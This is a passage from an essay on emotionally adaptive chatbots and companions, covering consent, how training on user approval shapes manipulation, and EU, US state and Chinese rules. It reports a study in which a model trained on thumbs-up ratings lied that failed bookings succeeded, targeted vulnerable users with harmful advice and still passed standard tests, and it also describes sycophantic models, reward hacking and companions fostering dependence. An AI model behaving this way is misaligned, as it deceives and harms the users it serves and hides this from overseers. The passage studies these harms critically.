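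But this is a reason to doubt that players have consented to those parts of the game, not a reason to lower the standard for chatbots. Someone who agrees to let strangers shoot at him in *Fortnite* hasn't also agreed to a sales pitch timed to his losing streak.

Role-play can also affect players' lives outside the game, and some people want it to. The justification for StartleMart was closer to a medical one, because it was meant to change how veterans coped in real shops. It could not be justified as fiction or by a promise that players would leave unchanged.

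### Friends, nurses and therapists

Games may be the wrong comparison, then. A good nurse lowers her voice for a frightened patient, and a friend who sees that you are upset drops the joke he was about to make. It would be absurd for either to ask permission first. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* considers AI in light of the norms for human roles such as carer or romantic partner. By that standard, an assistant that says it is sorry a user's dog has died before moving their dentist appointment needs no more consent than the nurse does.

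That seems right for small courtesies. But for anything that affects a person's decisions, we trust these people because of the constraints on them. A nurse has a duty to her patient and can lose her licence. A therapist has to keep confidences, works towards aims the client has agreed to, and should end the treatment when it is no longer needed. A friend has no professional code, but he gets tired and goes home, has to live with the results of his advice, may know the husband in question, and will lose the friendship if he turns out to have been using it.

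A product has none of these ties unless its maker or the law supplies them. Chen and Hiniker contrast human partners, who meet each other's needs out of mutual interest, with companies that profit when users invest in the relationship. A company can also change what its model is trained to achieve, for millions of users at once, without changing the model's friendly voice.

A car salesman adapts to our moods without any such ties, but his customers are wary. An assistant sounds something like the nurse, and its user can't tell whether the incentives behind its manner are the nurse's or the salesman's.

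### Children and teenagers

Adults may knowingly take risks with their feelings, but a child's consent counts for much less, so parents usually decide. With a horror game, they can check the age rating or watch for ten minutes. A companion app generates new replies for each child, so a parent who approves it can't know what those replies will be.

Role-play can help teenagers. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one described using fictional scenarios to approach painful experiences, because the distance made them easier to process. But in other accounts, users had trouble separating memories of chats from ordinary memories, and their expectations of relationships changed. One user had set up a character as a parent figure, and the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. These accounts can't show how common such experiences are. But that user had asked for something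 close to the opposite, so they hadn't consented to this, and a parent's permission couldn't have covered it either.

Disclosure also works less well for young users. Zagal and colleagues thought that young players may have trouble judging how much time a game will take. Judging how a companion is shaping their feelings is far harder. A company therefore can't rely on children's consent. It has to show that the adaptation is good for them, as a school or a children's hospital would.

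## Whose interests does the adaptation serve, and does intent matter?

A company that can't rely on a user's consent may still argue that the adaptation is good for her and that nobody meant to manipulate her. The second claim may well be true, because a model can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it to.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. The model talked to other language models playing users, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up, then repeated the process. They never told it to manipulate anyone.

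In one setting, the user asked the model to make a booking, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because these users rewarded encouragement. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

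Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted them without such hints.

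Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the harmful advice, though it improved the model's scores on the tests. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about errors but started talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

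These users were all simulated, and simulated users are a poor guide to individual people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models, then had GPT-4o simulate each person making the same comparison. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite 32% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When people were asked for their favourite in two different ways, their own answers matched 69% of the time.

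Real people's ratings still pushed models in a similar direction. The researchers had trained two of the four models on ratings that people had given two years earlier. These models flattered users more and acted more like a friend, and people liked both traits. The changes were small, about half a point on a ten-point scale, and far less serious than encouraging theft. But the training used a fixed set of old ratings, so the models couldn't learn by trial and error what else would please people.

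ChatGPT came closer to the simulated experiment in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company had made several changes at once and thought the combination had probably caused the problem.

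Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a wider range of harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They flagged conversations that risked leaving people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. The team also tested a model that predicts which replies people prefer, of the kind developers use to train chatbots. Choosing replies by its scores barely changed how common disempowering replies were, so such training may not worsen the problem but won't fix it.

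No study cited here has found a company's chatbot singling out its most vulnerable users, as the model in the simulation did. Such targeting would be hard to detect, though, because a developer who tested the chatbot on typical users would see only good behaviour.

### Who is responsible if nobody meant it?

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a website owner whose software tries out different designs and automatically keeps the most effective one. That design may contain a dark pattern that nobody intended. Zagal and colleagues' definition and Noggle's early account of manipulation both require intent, so neither covers this case. Such definitions are too generous to companies that automate, because the more a company leaves to automatic training, the less it can be said to intend.

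The system itself may have something like an intention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how the behaviour affects some objective. One test they review is whether the system had alternatives, could detect the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the idea of system intent to distinguish purposeful manipulation from accidents.

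That is a sensible distinction, but it's hard to apply to a chatbot. A transcript doesn't reveal intent, so *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, doesn't rely on it to identify deception. It checks whether the conversation misrepresented something that mattered. A model's written reasoning isn't much more helpful. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so anyone who took that reasoning at face value would conclude that the model meant well.

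It is easier to judge the company. One way is to look at the training target, which the company chose and can disclose. Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference to people's reasons can also work this way, because Klenk allows us to ask what a feature is for without asking what anyone intended. A "watch next video" button counts as manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to show them a reason to watch. This approach would flag a chatbot trained to maximise time spent. It is less useful when the target is thumbs-up ratings, because these seem a reasonable way to find out whether a reply helped, and it misses habits that a model picks up from human writing.

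Another way is to hold the company responsible for the effects it could have foreseen. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes foreseeability as one ground for attributing intention to an AI system. By April 2025, OpenAI had good reason to expect that training on users' ratings would encourage flattery, because researchers had been warning about it for years. But almost any effect looks foreseeable afterwards, and a company that tried something really new would have an excuse the first time.

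OpenAI's failure to check for sycophancy is the most convincing basis for blame in the ChatGPT case. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only to pursue an aim and be reckless about how he achieves it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests tracked it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and later admitted this was "the wrong call".

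A duty to check would achieve little if companies could meet it with the standard tests, because the manipulative model in the simulation passed them. Williams and colleagues suggest also inspecting suspicious replies from the kinds of conversation used in training, where the harmful behaviour is most likely to appear.

Intent still affects how much we should blame a company, but it makes much less difference to someone whose chatbot has encouraged him to start taking drugs again. Lack of intent also stops being an excuse when a company finds out what its model is doing and chooses to leave it running.

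### Time, approval and well-being

Whether the adaptation serves the user depends largely on what the company is trying to increase. Suppose a student tells a chatbot at midnight that she is terrified of tomorrow's exam. Offering to test her on one more topic would keep her online. Telling her she'll do brilliantly would probably earn a thumbs-up. Suggesting that she go to bed might do her the most good, but it would end the session and could easily annoy her. The target the company chooses determines how the chatbot responds, just as it determines how EA's matchmaking formula pairs players.

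Few companies would admit to wanting as much of people's time as possible. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a way to train AI on simulated engagement, with the stated aim of long-term satisfaction. It acknowledges that others could use simulated rewards to encourage addictive behaviour. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people have done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return because they have become dependent on it, and data on return visits doesn't distinguish between the two.

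Approval in the moment has the weakness that OpenAI discovered, which is one reason why *Position* (2026) argues for training models on well-being instead.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people talked to chatbots with different levels of friendliness, shows how these targets can favor different designs. After each conversation, friendly versions left people's mood about 2.5 points out of 100 higher than cold ones did, but that advantage faded over the month and brought no lasting benefit. A company that asked people how they felt after each chat would therefore choose a friendly version, but it would have no reason to do so if it checked on them a month later instead. Across all versions, 23% of people became sadder at the end of their conversations as the month went on while liking the chatbot less, so they might keep coming back even as their ratings fell.

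Well-being over months is the best of the three targets and the hardest to use. A company would have to wait for the results, and a new job or a bereavement could affect well-being more than anything a chatbot wrote. *RLHS* (2025) tests a compromise, in which raters see the advice's simulated consequences before they judge it. In three advice tasks, this led to better outcomes for users than immediate ratings did, and satisfaction stayed high. The method should work best where advice has a clear result, and it is much more doubtful that a simulation could predict how someone will feel about her divorce in six months.

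### When a companion shapes its own judge

A company that asked users after six months whether a companion had been good for them might still get a misleading answer. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that developers usually treat people's preferences as fixed and try to build systems that satisfy them. But a companion that someone talks to every day can change what she wants from it and how she judges whether she is getting it. If her ratings then guide its training, those changes can raise its ratings even if it serves her no better.

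They call this "social reward hacking", after reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. A companion might make its user need more comfort and then earn high ratings for comforting her. They think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is no attacker to guard against.

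The four-week trial offers some evidence that preferences do shift. People who used a friendly version for the month were about 6 points out of 100 more interested in future AI companionship than people who used a cold one. They also rated the AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. A single conversation had no significant effect on people's interest in companionship a month later. So when a long-term user says her companion is just what she wants, using it may have helped shape that preference.

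But friends and teachers change what we want too. Someone who learns to love opera from her husband hasn't been manipulated, even though he benefits from having her company there. Kirk and colleagues concede that legitimate changes in preference are difficult to tell from undue influence. One approach, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, is to compare people with how they would have changed without the system. A randomised trial can do that for a group, but not for an individual user. And even if a trial shows that a companion changed people, it doesn't show whether the change was bad.

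### Who decides what is good for the user?

If a company doesn't trust users' ratings, it has to rely on some other judgement. An adult may know that her companion flatters her and enjoy it anyway, and a company that profits from her is poorly placed to decide what is good for her. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its values for the user's risks disempowering her, even if it is well intended. They also acknowledge that the high ratings for conversations they flagged could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Some people do want to be told what to do, and it seems high-handed to insist that they think through every decision themselves.

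The charge of paternalism is strongest when a company decides what is good for someone and steers her towards it without telling her, and much weaker when she sets the goal herself, such as by asking her chatbot to nag her about going to bed. People seem to prefer setting the goal themselves. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of different methods of personalisation out of 100. Methods based on what they had said they wanted, or on their ratings of replies, averaged 74, while methods that inferred things about them averaged 52. The least acceptable methods used their bodily responses or psychological traits, which is a problem for anyone building an affective loop.

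Asking the woman what she wants doesn't settle everything. She wanted to be in bed by midnight, but at midnight she may want to keep talking, and someone has to decide which wish counts. In a crisis, her safety should come before her independence, as Sharma and colleagues also accept.

A company also can't avoid influencing people by refusing to adapt. If a man writes that his wife died this morning and gets a list of funeral directors, the reply will affect him too, and he may well feel worse for having written. At the end of the four-week trial, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. This is evidence against coldness, but it doesn't support adapting to every mood. Still, sympathy for a widower is an easy adaptation to defend, and it needn't involve agreeing with anything he believes.

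### A break-up at one in the morning

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant at one in the morning that her boyfriend has just ended their three-year relationship, that she can't sleep, and that she wants to text him. Here are three replies it could give:

- **Comfort and information.** It says it is sorry, and that many people can't sleep on a night like this. It suggests that she write the text now but decide in the morning whether to send it, and asks whether she has a friend she could ring tomorrow.
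- **Flattery.** It says that she did nothing wrong, that he is obviously a narcissist and that he never deserved her. It then drafts a message telling him so.
- **Reliance.** It says that it will never leave her as he did, that she needn't bother her friends with this, and that she should tell it everything from the beginning.

Training for approval would probably favour the flattery, and training for time spent the reliance. The comforting reply seems best for her over the following months, though that depends on facts the assistant may not have. If the boyfriend had been hitting her, telling her clearly that this was abuse could be more useful than balanced advice.

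*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models become more sycophantic when a message contains emotional context. It calls this a strategy to keep users engaged, but more agreement with upset people doesn't by itself show a strategy. Sharma and colleagues found long conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. They also found about 50 cases in which people had sent partners, relatives or others messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many immediately regretted sending them, and one complained that "it wasn't me".

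Four checks help to tell the replies apart, but each can go wrong.

**What did the company optimise?** If it trained the assistant to increase time spent, we should be suspicious of the offer to hear everything from the beginning. But the comforting reply might also earn a thumbs-up and bring her back, so a bad target can still produce a good reply. A model trained on a well-chosen target may still give a bad reply like "he never deserved you", simply because human friends often say it and the model learned the line from them. The user usually can't find out what the target was.

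One way to judge a reply is to ask whether it would still work if the company explained why the assistant wrote it. "We suggested waiting because people often regret what they send at night" would not harm the comforting reply, but "We told you not to bother your friends because people who rely on us stay longer" would ruin the other. The test works only if the explanation is true, and the company may not know the real reason. It could sincerely say that the assistant offered to listen because the user was alone, much as the model's stated reason for its worst advice in the simulation was concern for the user. Some flattery may also still work after an honest explanation, as it did on people who saw warnings about sycophancy.

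**Is leaving easy?** The reliance reply does badly because it prompts her to tell the whole story and discourages her from turning to anyone else. The flattering reply passes easily because she can close the app at once, but the damage begins when she then sends the text. The comforting reply ends with a question, so it would score poorly on a crude test that counted questions as attempts to keep her talking. The check also fails to detect a problem when a user can leave whenever she likes but comes back every night.

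**Does she endorse it later?** This test protects best against paternalism because it lets her judge the reply herself, and it would flag the message she wishes she hadn't sent. But it fails when the reply has changed the beliefs she uses to judge it. In about 50 other cases that Sharma and colleagues describe, people had adopted false beliefs that Claude had supported, and many had acted on them. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. If the assistant convinces this woman that her boyfriend is a narcissist, she may be grateful for years, particularly if she never speaks to him again. Someone who has come to rely on the assistant may also be grateful for that reliance.

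A company could reduce this problem by asking her, before anything has gone wrong, how she would want the assistant to respond on a night like this. Her answer would at least come before the flattery, but if she has been talking to the assistant for a year, it may already have influenced what she asks for.

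## What do laws and developers' own rules forbid?

The strictest new rules mostly protect children. Rules that protect adults tend to apply only to serious harm or to require only a notice. For example, an assistant that flatters an adult after a break-up and drafts a furious message to her ex-boyfriend probably breaks no law written for AI. If she were 17 and lived in New York, the assistant's maker could face a penalty of up to $25,000 from January 1, 2027.

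### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. The main ban applies to a system on the EU market if three things are true:

- It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she does something she would not otherwise have done.
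- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets these tests. They don't bind the courts, but they take a position on two questions that philosophers disagree about. Under the guidelines, the influence doesn't have to be hidden, because people may be aware of it and still unable to resist, and nobody has to intend it. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to manipulate people because manipulation earns it better ratings, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. A company has a defence if the manipulation was "merely incidental" and it took proper precautions against any serious harm that was likely, which would be hard to argue if it never checked.

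Authorities normally assess how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches. This test would miss a chatbot that treats nearly all users well but targets a few gullible ones, so the Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

The harm test excludes much of what companions do from the ban. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. The test considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the people affected are. One of the Commission's examples of a potentially banned system is a companion that makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. But the Commission says a companion can legally use affective computing to make itself more appealing and keep users more engaged, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy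 dependency.

So the Act doesn't ban systems from adapting to emotions, even to increase engagement. A message that keeps a departing user for another 80 seconds would surely not count as significant harm. Months of lost sleep might, since the Commission mentions insomnia as a possible result of addictive design.

The Act's threshold of significant harm also applies to selling. The European Commission calls it manipulation when a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Selling a frightened player a weapon when his pulse peaks is very similar. But one unwise purchase in a game is unlikely to count as significant harm, so the Act could allow the sale even if it is manipulative.

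A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The authorities needn't show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the people affected may already be less able to make one. The Commission's examples include a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, and a humanlike AI that fosters unhealthy attachment in children. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these situations, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult has to rely on the main ban, which leaves an awkward gap in protection because many people use such products for company.

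### Reading a voice and reading a message

The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The Act bans these systems at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may therefore use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. In other settings, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings extra duties.

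Inferring mood from text alone does not legally count as emotion recognition. The European Commission gives the example of software that analyses an article's wording to identify its tone. A chatbot that infers from the message "My dog died this morning" that the user is sad is therefore not covered either. Software that infers emotion from how someone types, such as the rhythm of their keystrokes, is covered.

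Hume's EVI, which measures the tune and rhythm of speech, almost certainly counts as an emotion recognition system under the EU's AI Act. General voice models such as GPT-Live are harder to classify, because the definition covers systems whose purpose is to infer emotions, and a company could argue that its model uses tone only to hold a conversation. Heartbeats also count as biometric data. If the software in a horror game like *Nevermind*, which responds to the player's heart rate, qualifies as AI, the Act might regulate it more strictly than a companion that has read two years of messages about a user's marriage, because text messages are not biometric data.

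This makes some sense, because people can control their words more easily than their pulse, and the Act's preamble raises serious doubts about the science of detecting emotions. But someone who writes to an AI companion every night may reveal far more than their pulse would, and the companion can act on it just as well.

The Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and anyone using emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It also notes that providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the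 content those systems generate. The AI Omnibus, the amending law that allowed this delay, also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition until December 2027.

For now, the Act requires a text companion that doesn't violate the bans to disclose little beyond the fact that it is an AI. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, such a label did not reduce a chatbot's influence.

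### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law already forbids misleading and aggressive selling, whether or not the harm is significant. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal is not yet law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

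The proposal would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever kind of business runs them. Because the test is the likely effect, a regulator wouldn't have to prove what the designer intended. The Commission could add to a blacklist of specific deceptive designs and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements. It is unclear whether a companion's plea counts as part of an "interface", since the word suggests buttons and menus.

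The proposal would also recognise that a misfortune can make a consumer vulnerable if it is grave enough to impair her judgement, which might cover someone newly bereaved. But its article on advertising does not include a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment.

The proposal deals with users' time as well as their money. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the proposal and a separate one on children's safety, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Users would be able to switch off addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness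 Act*), but they would have to find the switch and use it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal puts too much of the work on users.

### Rules for games

Games would face some of the most specific rules. Stanciuc reports that the proposal would ban loot boxes for minors. It would also require sellers to show the real price of anything sold for a paid virtual currency. In games aimed at minors or known to attract them, these currencies would stay disabled for minors until a parent approved. A leaked draft would have let players of any age switch off loot boxes, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026).

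Until now, European countries have mostly argued over whether loot boxes are gambling. Belgium's regulator decided in 2018 that paid ones were. In 2022, the highest Dutch administrative court overturned a penalty against EA over the card packs in *FIFA*. A ban written specifically for loot boxes applies whether or not they count as gambling.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, has brought cases under general rules against unfair practices. In December 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle charges that *Fortnite* had led players into unwanted purchases. The FTC alleged that a player could buy something by pressing a single button while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Epic agreed to pay another $275 million over children's privacy. In January 2025, the maker of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million and to stop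 selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent.

The regulator's case over *Fortnite* purchases rested on a confusing button and a list of charges that players hadn't meant to make, not on emotion. When an AI companion makes a user feel guilty about leaving, she presses the button she meant to press, and she may lose an hour of sleep, which doesn't appear on any bill.

### Twelve features New York bars for minors

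New York's new law targets such behaviour directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also known as S9051B, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Eight concern how the AI relates to the user:

- suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over her
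- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- asking unprompted questions about her emotions, or commenting on them, beyond directly answering her
- using personal or health information that she gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago
- deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature
- any other simulation of companionship, or deception of minors, that the state's attorney general identifies in regulations

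The remaining four cover promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexually explicit material; and putting engagement ahead of the system's safety guardrails.

The list would cover most of the pleading that De Freitas and his colleagues recorded when users said goodbye. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an emotional appeal from a system claiming to have emotions. But "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people longest, isn't clearly on the list. The item on engagement applies only if the system overrides its own safety guardrails, and an app may have no guardrail against this kind of teasing. Unless the attorney general adds the tactic to the list, it might remain legal even with children.

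The list could also prohibit ordinary kindness. If a 15-year-old writes that her dog has died, replying "I'm so sorry" could suggest that the chatbot has feelings. The next day, the chatbot couldn't use what she had told it to ask how she was coping. Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). In the same report, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the strongest of its kind in the country.

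The law covers generative AI that answers in ordinary language and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it is sold as a companion. This appears to include general assistants. The law exempts customer service, internal business use and tools for research or technical help, but public-facing tools are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else. In a memo on an earlier version (*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*), the Business Council of New York State objected that it would cover homework tutors and language-learning apps. The objection seems fair for the final text too, since a tutor could easily imply a professional relationship with a pupil or praise the pupil's work too warmly.

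Adults get some incidental protection, because a company can't offer these features until it has verified that a user isn't a minor, and it can't just take her word for it. Once she passes the check, the law no longer prohibits the companion from begging her to stay.

Only the attorney general can enforce the ban. The office can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

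### Other American states

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is much milder. It requires companies to have a procedure for companion users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the companion must remind her at least every three hours that it isn't human and that she should take a break. Unlike New York's new law, SB 243 lets people who have been harmed bring their own lawsuits.

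*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion laws that 12 states had passed by September, including California's and an earlier one in New York. All 12 require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent emotional dependency and manipulative ways of increasing engagement, such as points or rewards. Ani's affection score could be a problem under these rules if xAI knew that a user was a minor.

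Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors an AI companion if it could reasonably foresee that the system is capable of certain harmful interactions, so the company can't avoid responsibility simply by arguing that it never meant its model to behave badly. Washington's law protects adults a little more than most such laws because it requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user.

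Eleven of the 12 laws exempt narrow uses, such as limited video game features. These exemptions give something like the magic circle legal force. An innkeeper character who talks only about the game can beg the player to stay, but the exemption would be hard to claim if he also discussed the player's divorce.

California has since gone further to protect children. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children each year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). An audit could detect problems that a list of banned phrases would miss, but only if auditors test more than typical conversations.

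### China's approach to leaving

China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025, and final rules followed in 2026. The draft protected adults as well as children. It barred companies from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It also required emotional companionship services to provide an easy way out and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, whether by pressing a button or typing certain words. This requirement deals with the curiosity hook far more simply than New York's list does.

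Unlike the EU, which treats some emotion detection as a risk, the Chinese draft also required companies to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. Melhart and colleagues had suggested that game companies could use emotion detection in a similar protective way. This could help someone in trouble, but it would also give the company a detailed record of their moods.

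### Feature, effect or intent

These rules target different things, and most don't require a regulator to prove intent.

| Rule | What it targets | Protection for adults |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | A technique whose aim or effect is to distort behaviour, plus significant harm | Yes, but only against serious harm |
| EU transparency duties | Features: interacting with an AI, or biometric emotion recognition | A notice |
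| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Likely effect, plus a blacklist of features | Yes, with extra rules for minors |
| FTC action against Epic | Effect: charges players didn't want | Yes |
| New York's S9051B | Twelve features | Only until the company has checked their age |
| The 12 earlier state laws | Mostly features | Mainly notices and help in a crisis |
| China's 2025 draft | Design goals, which come close to intent, plus features | Yes |

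A rule against a specific feature is easier to check, because an inspector can read the transcript, but it also catches harmless cases, and companies can design around it. A rule about effects adapts better to new techniques, but it is hard to prove that a companion, rather than something else in the person's life, caused their distress.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules for everyday conversations with adults often go further than the law. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, rejects flattery and says Claude shouldn't try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. It says people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because Claude does them good. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's view that a feeling should fit the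 facts. Businesses that build on Claude can give it another personality, but they can't have it manipulate users against users' interests.

The constitution also offers two tests. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and an influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. Both are sensible, but a user's reflection is a poor guide once the model has changed what she believes, and some flattery works even on users who have been warned about it.

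OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, separates tone from content. A model can sympathise with a user's view, but it shouldn't change its own position just to agree with her. It also mustn't steer people towards its own agenda. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on supporting users' ties with other people and discouraging isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. The "never bother your friends with this" reply to the break-up would plainly violate that section.

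In 2024, the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 7014, a standard on the ethics of systems that emulate empathy. It covers technology that identifies, responds to or simulates emotional states, so it includes text companions that the EU's definition of emotion recognition leaves out. The standard is voluntary, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring it.

Company rules also work only as well as the training and testing behind them. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Despite its constitution, Claude Opus 5.5 failed more than a quarter of the checks in EUDAIMONIA's deliberately provocative tests.

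Ordinary consumer law may therefore matter more to adults than any rule written for chatbots. It doesn't depend on a user's age or on whether the company calls its product a companion. Levy reports that in October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. These allegations are still unproven.
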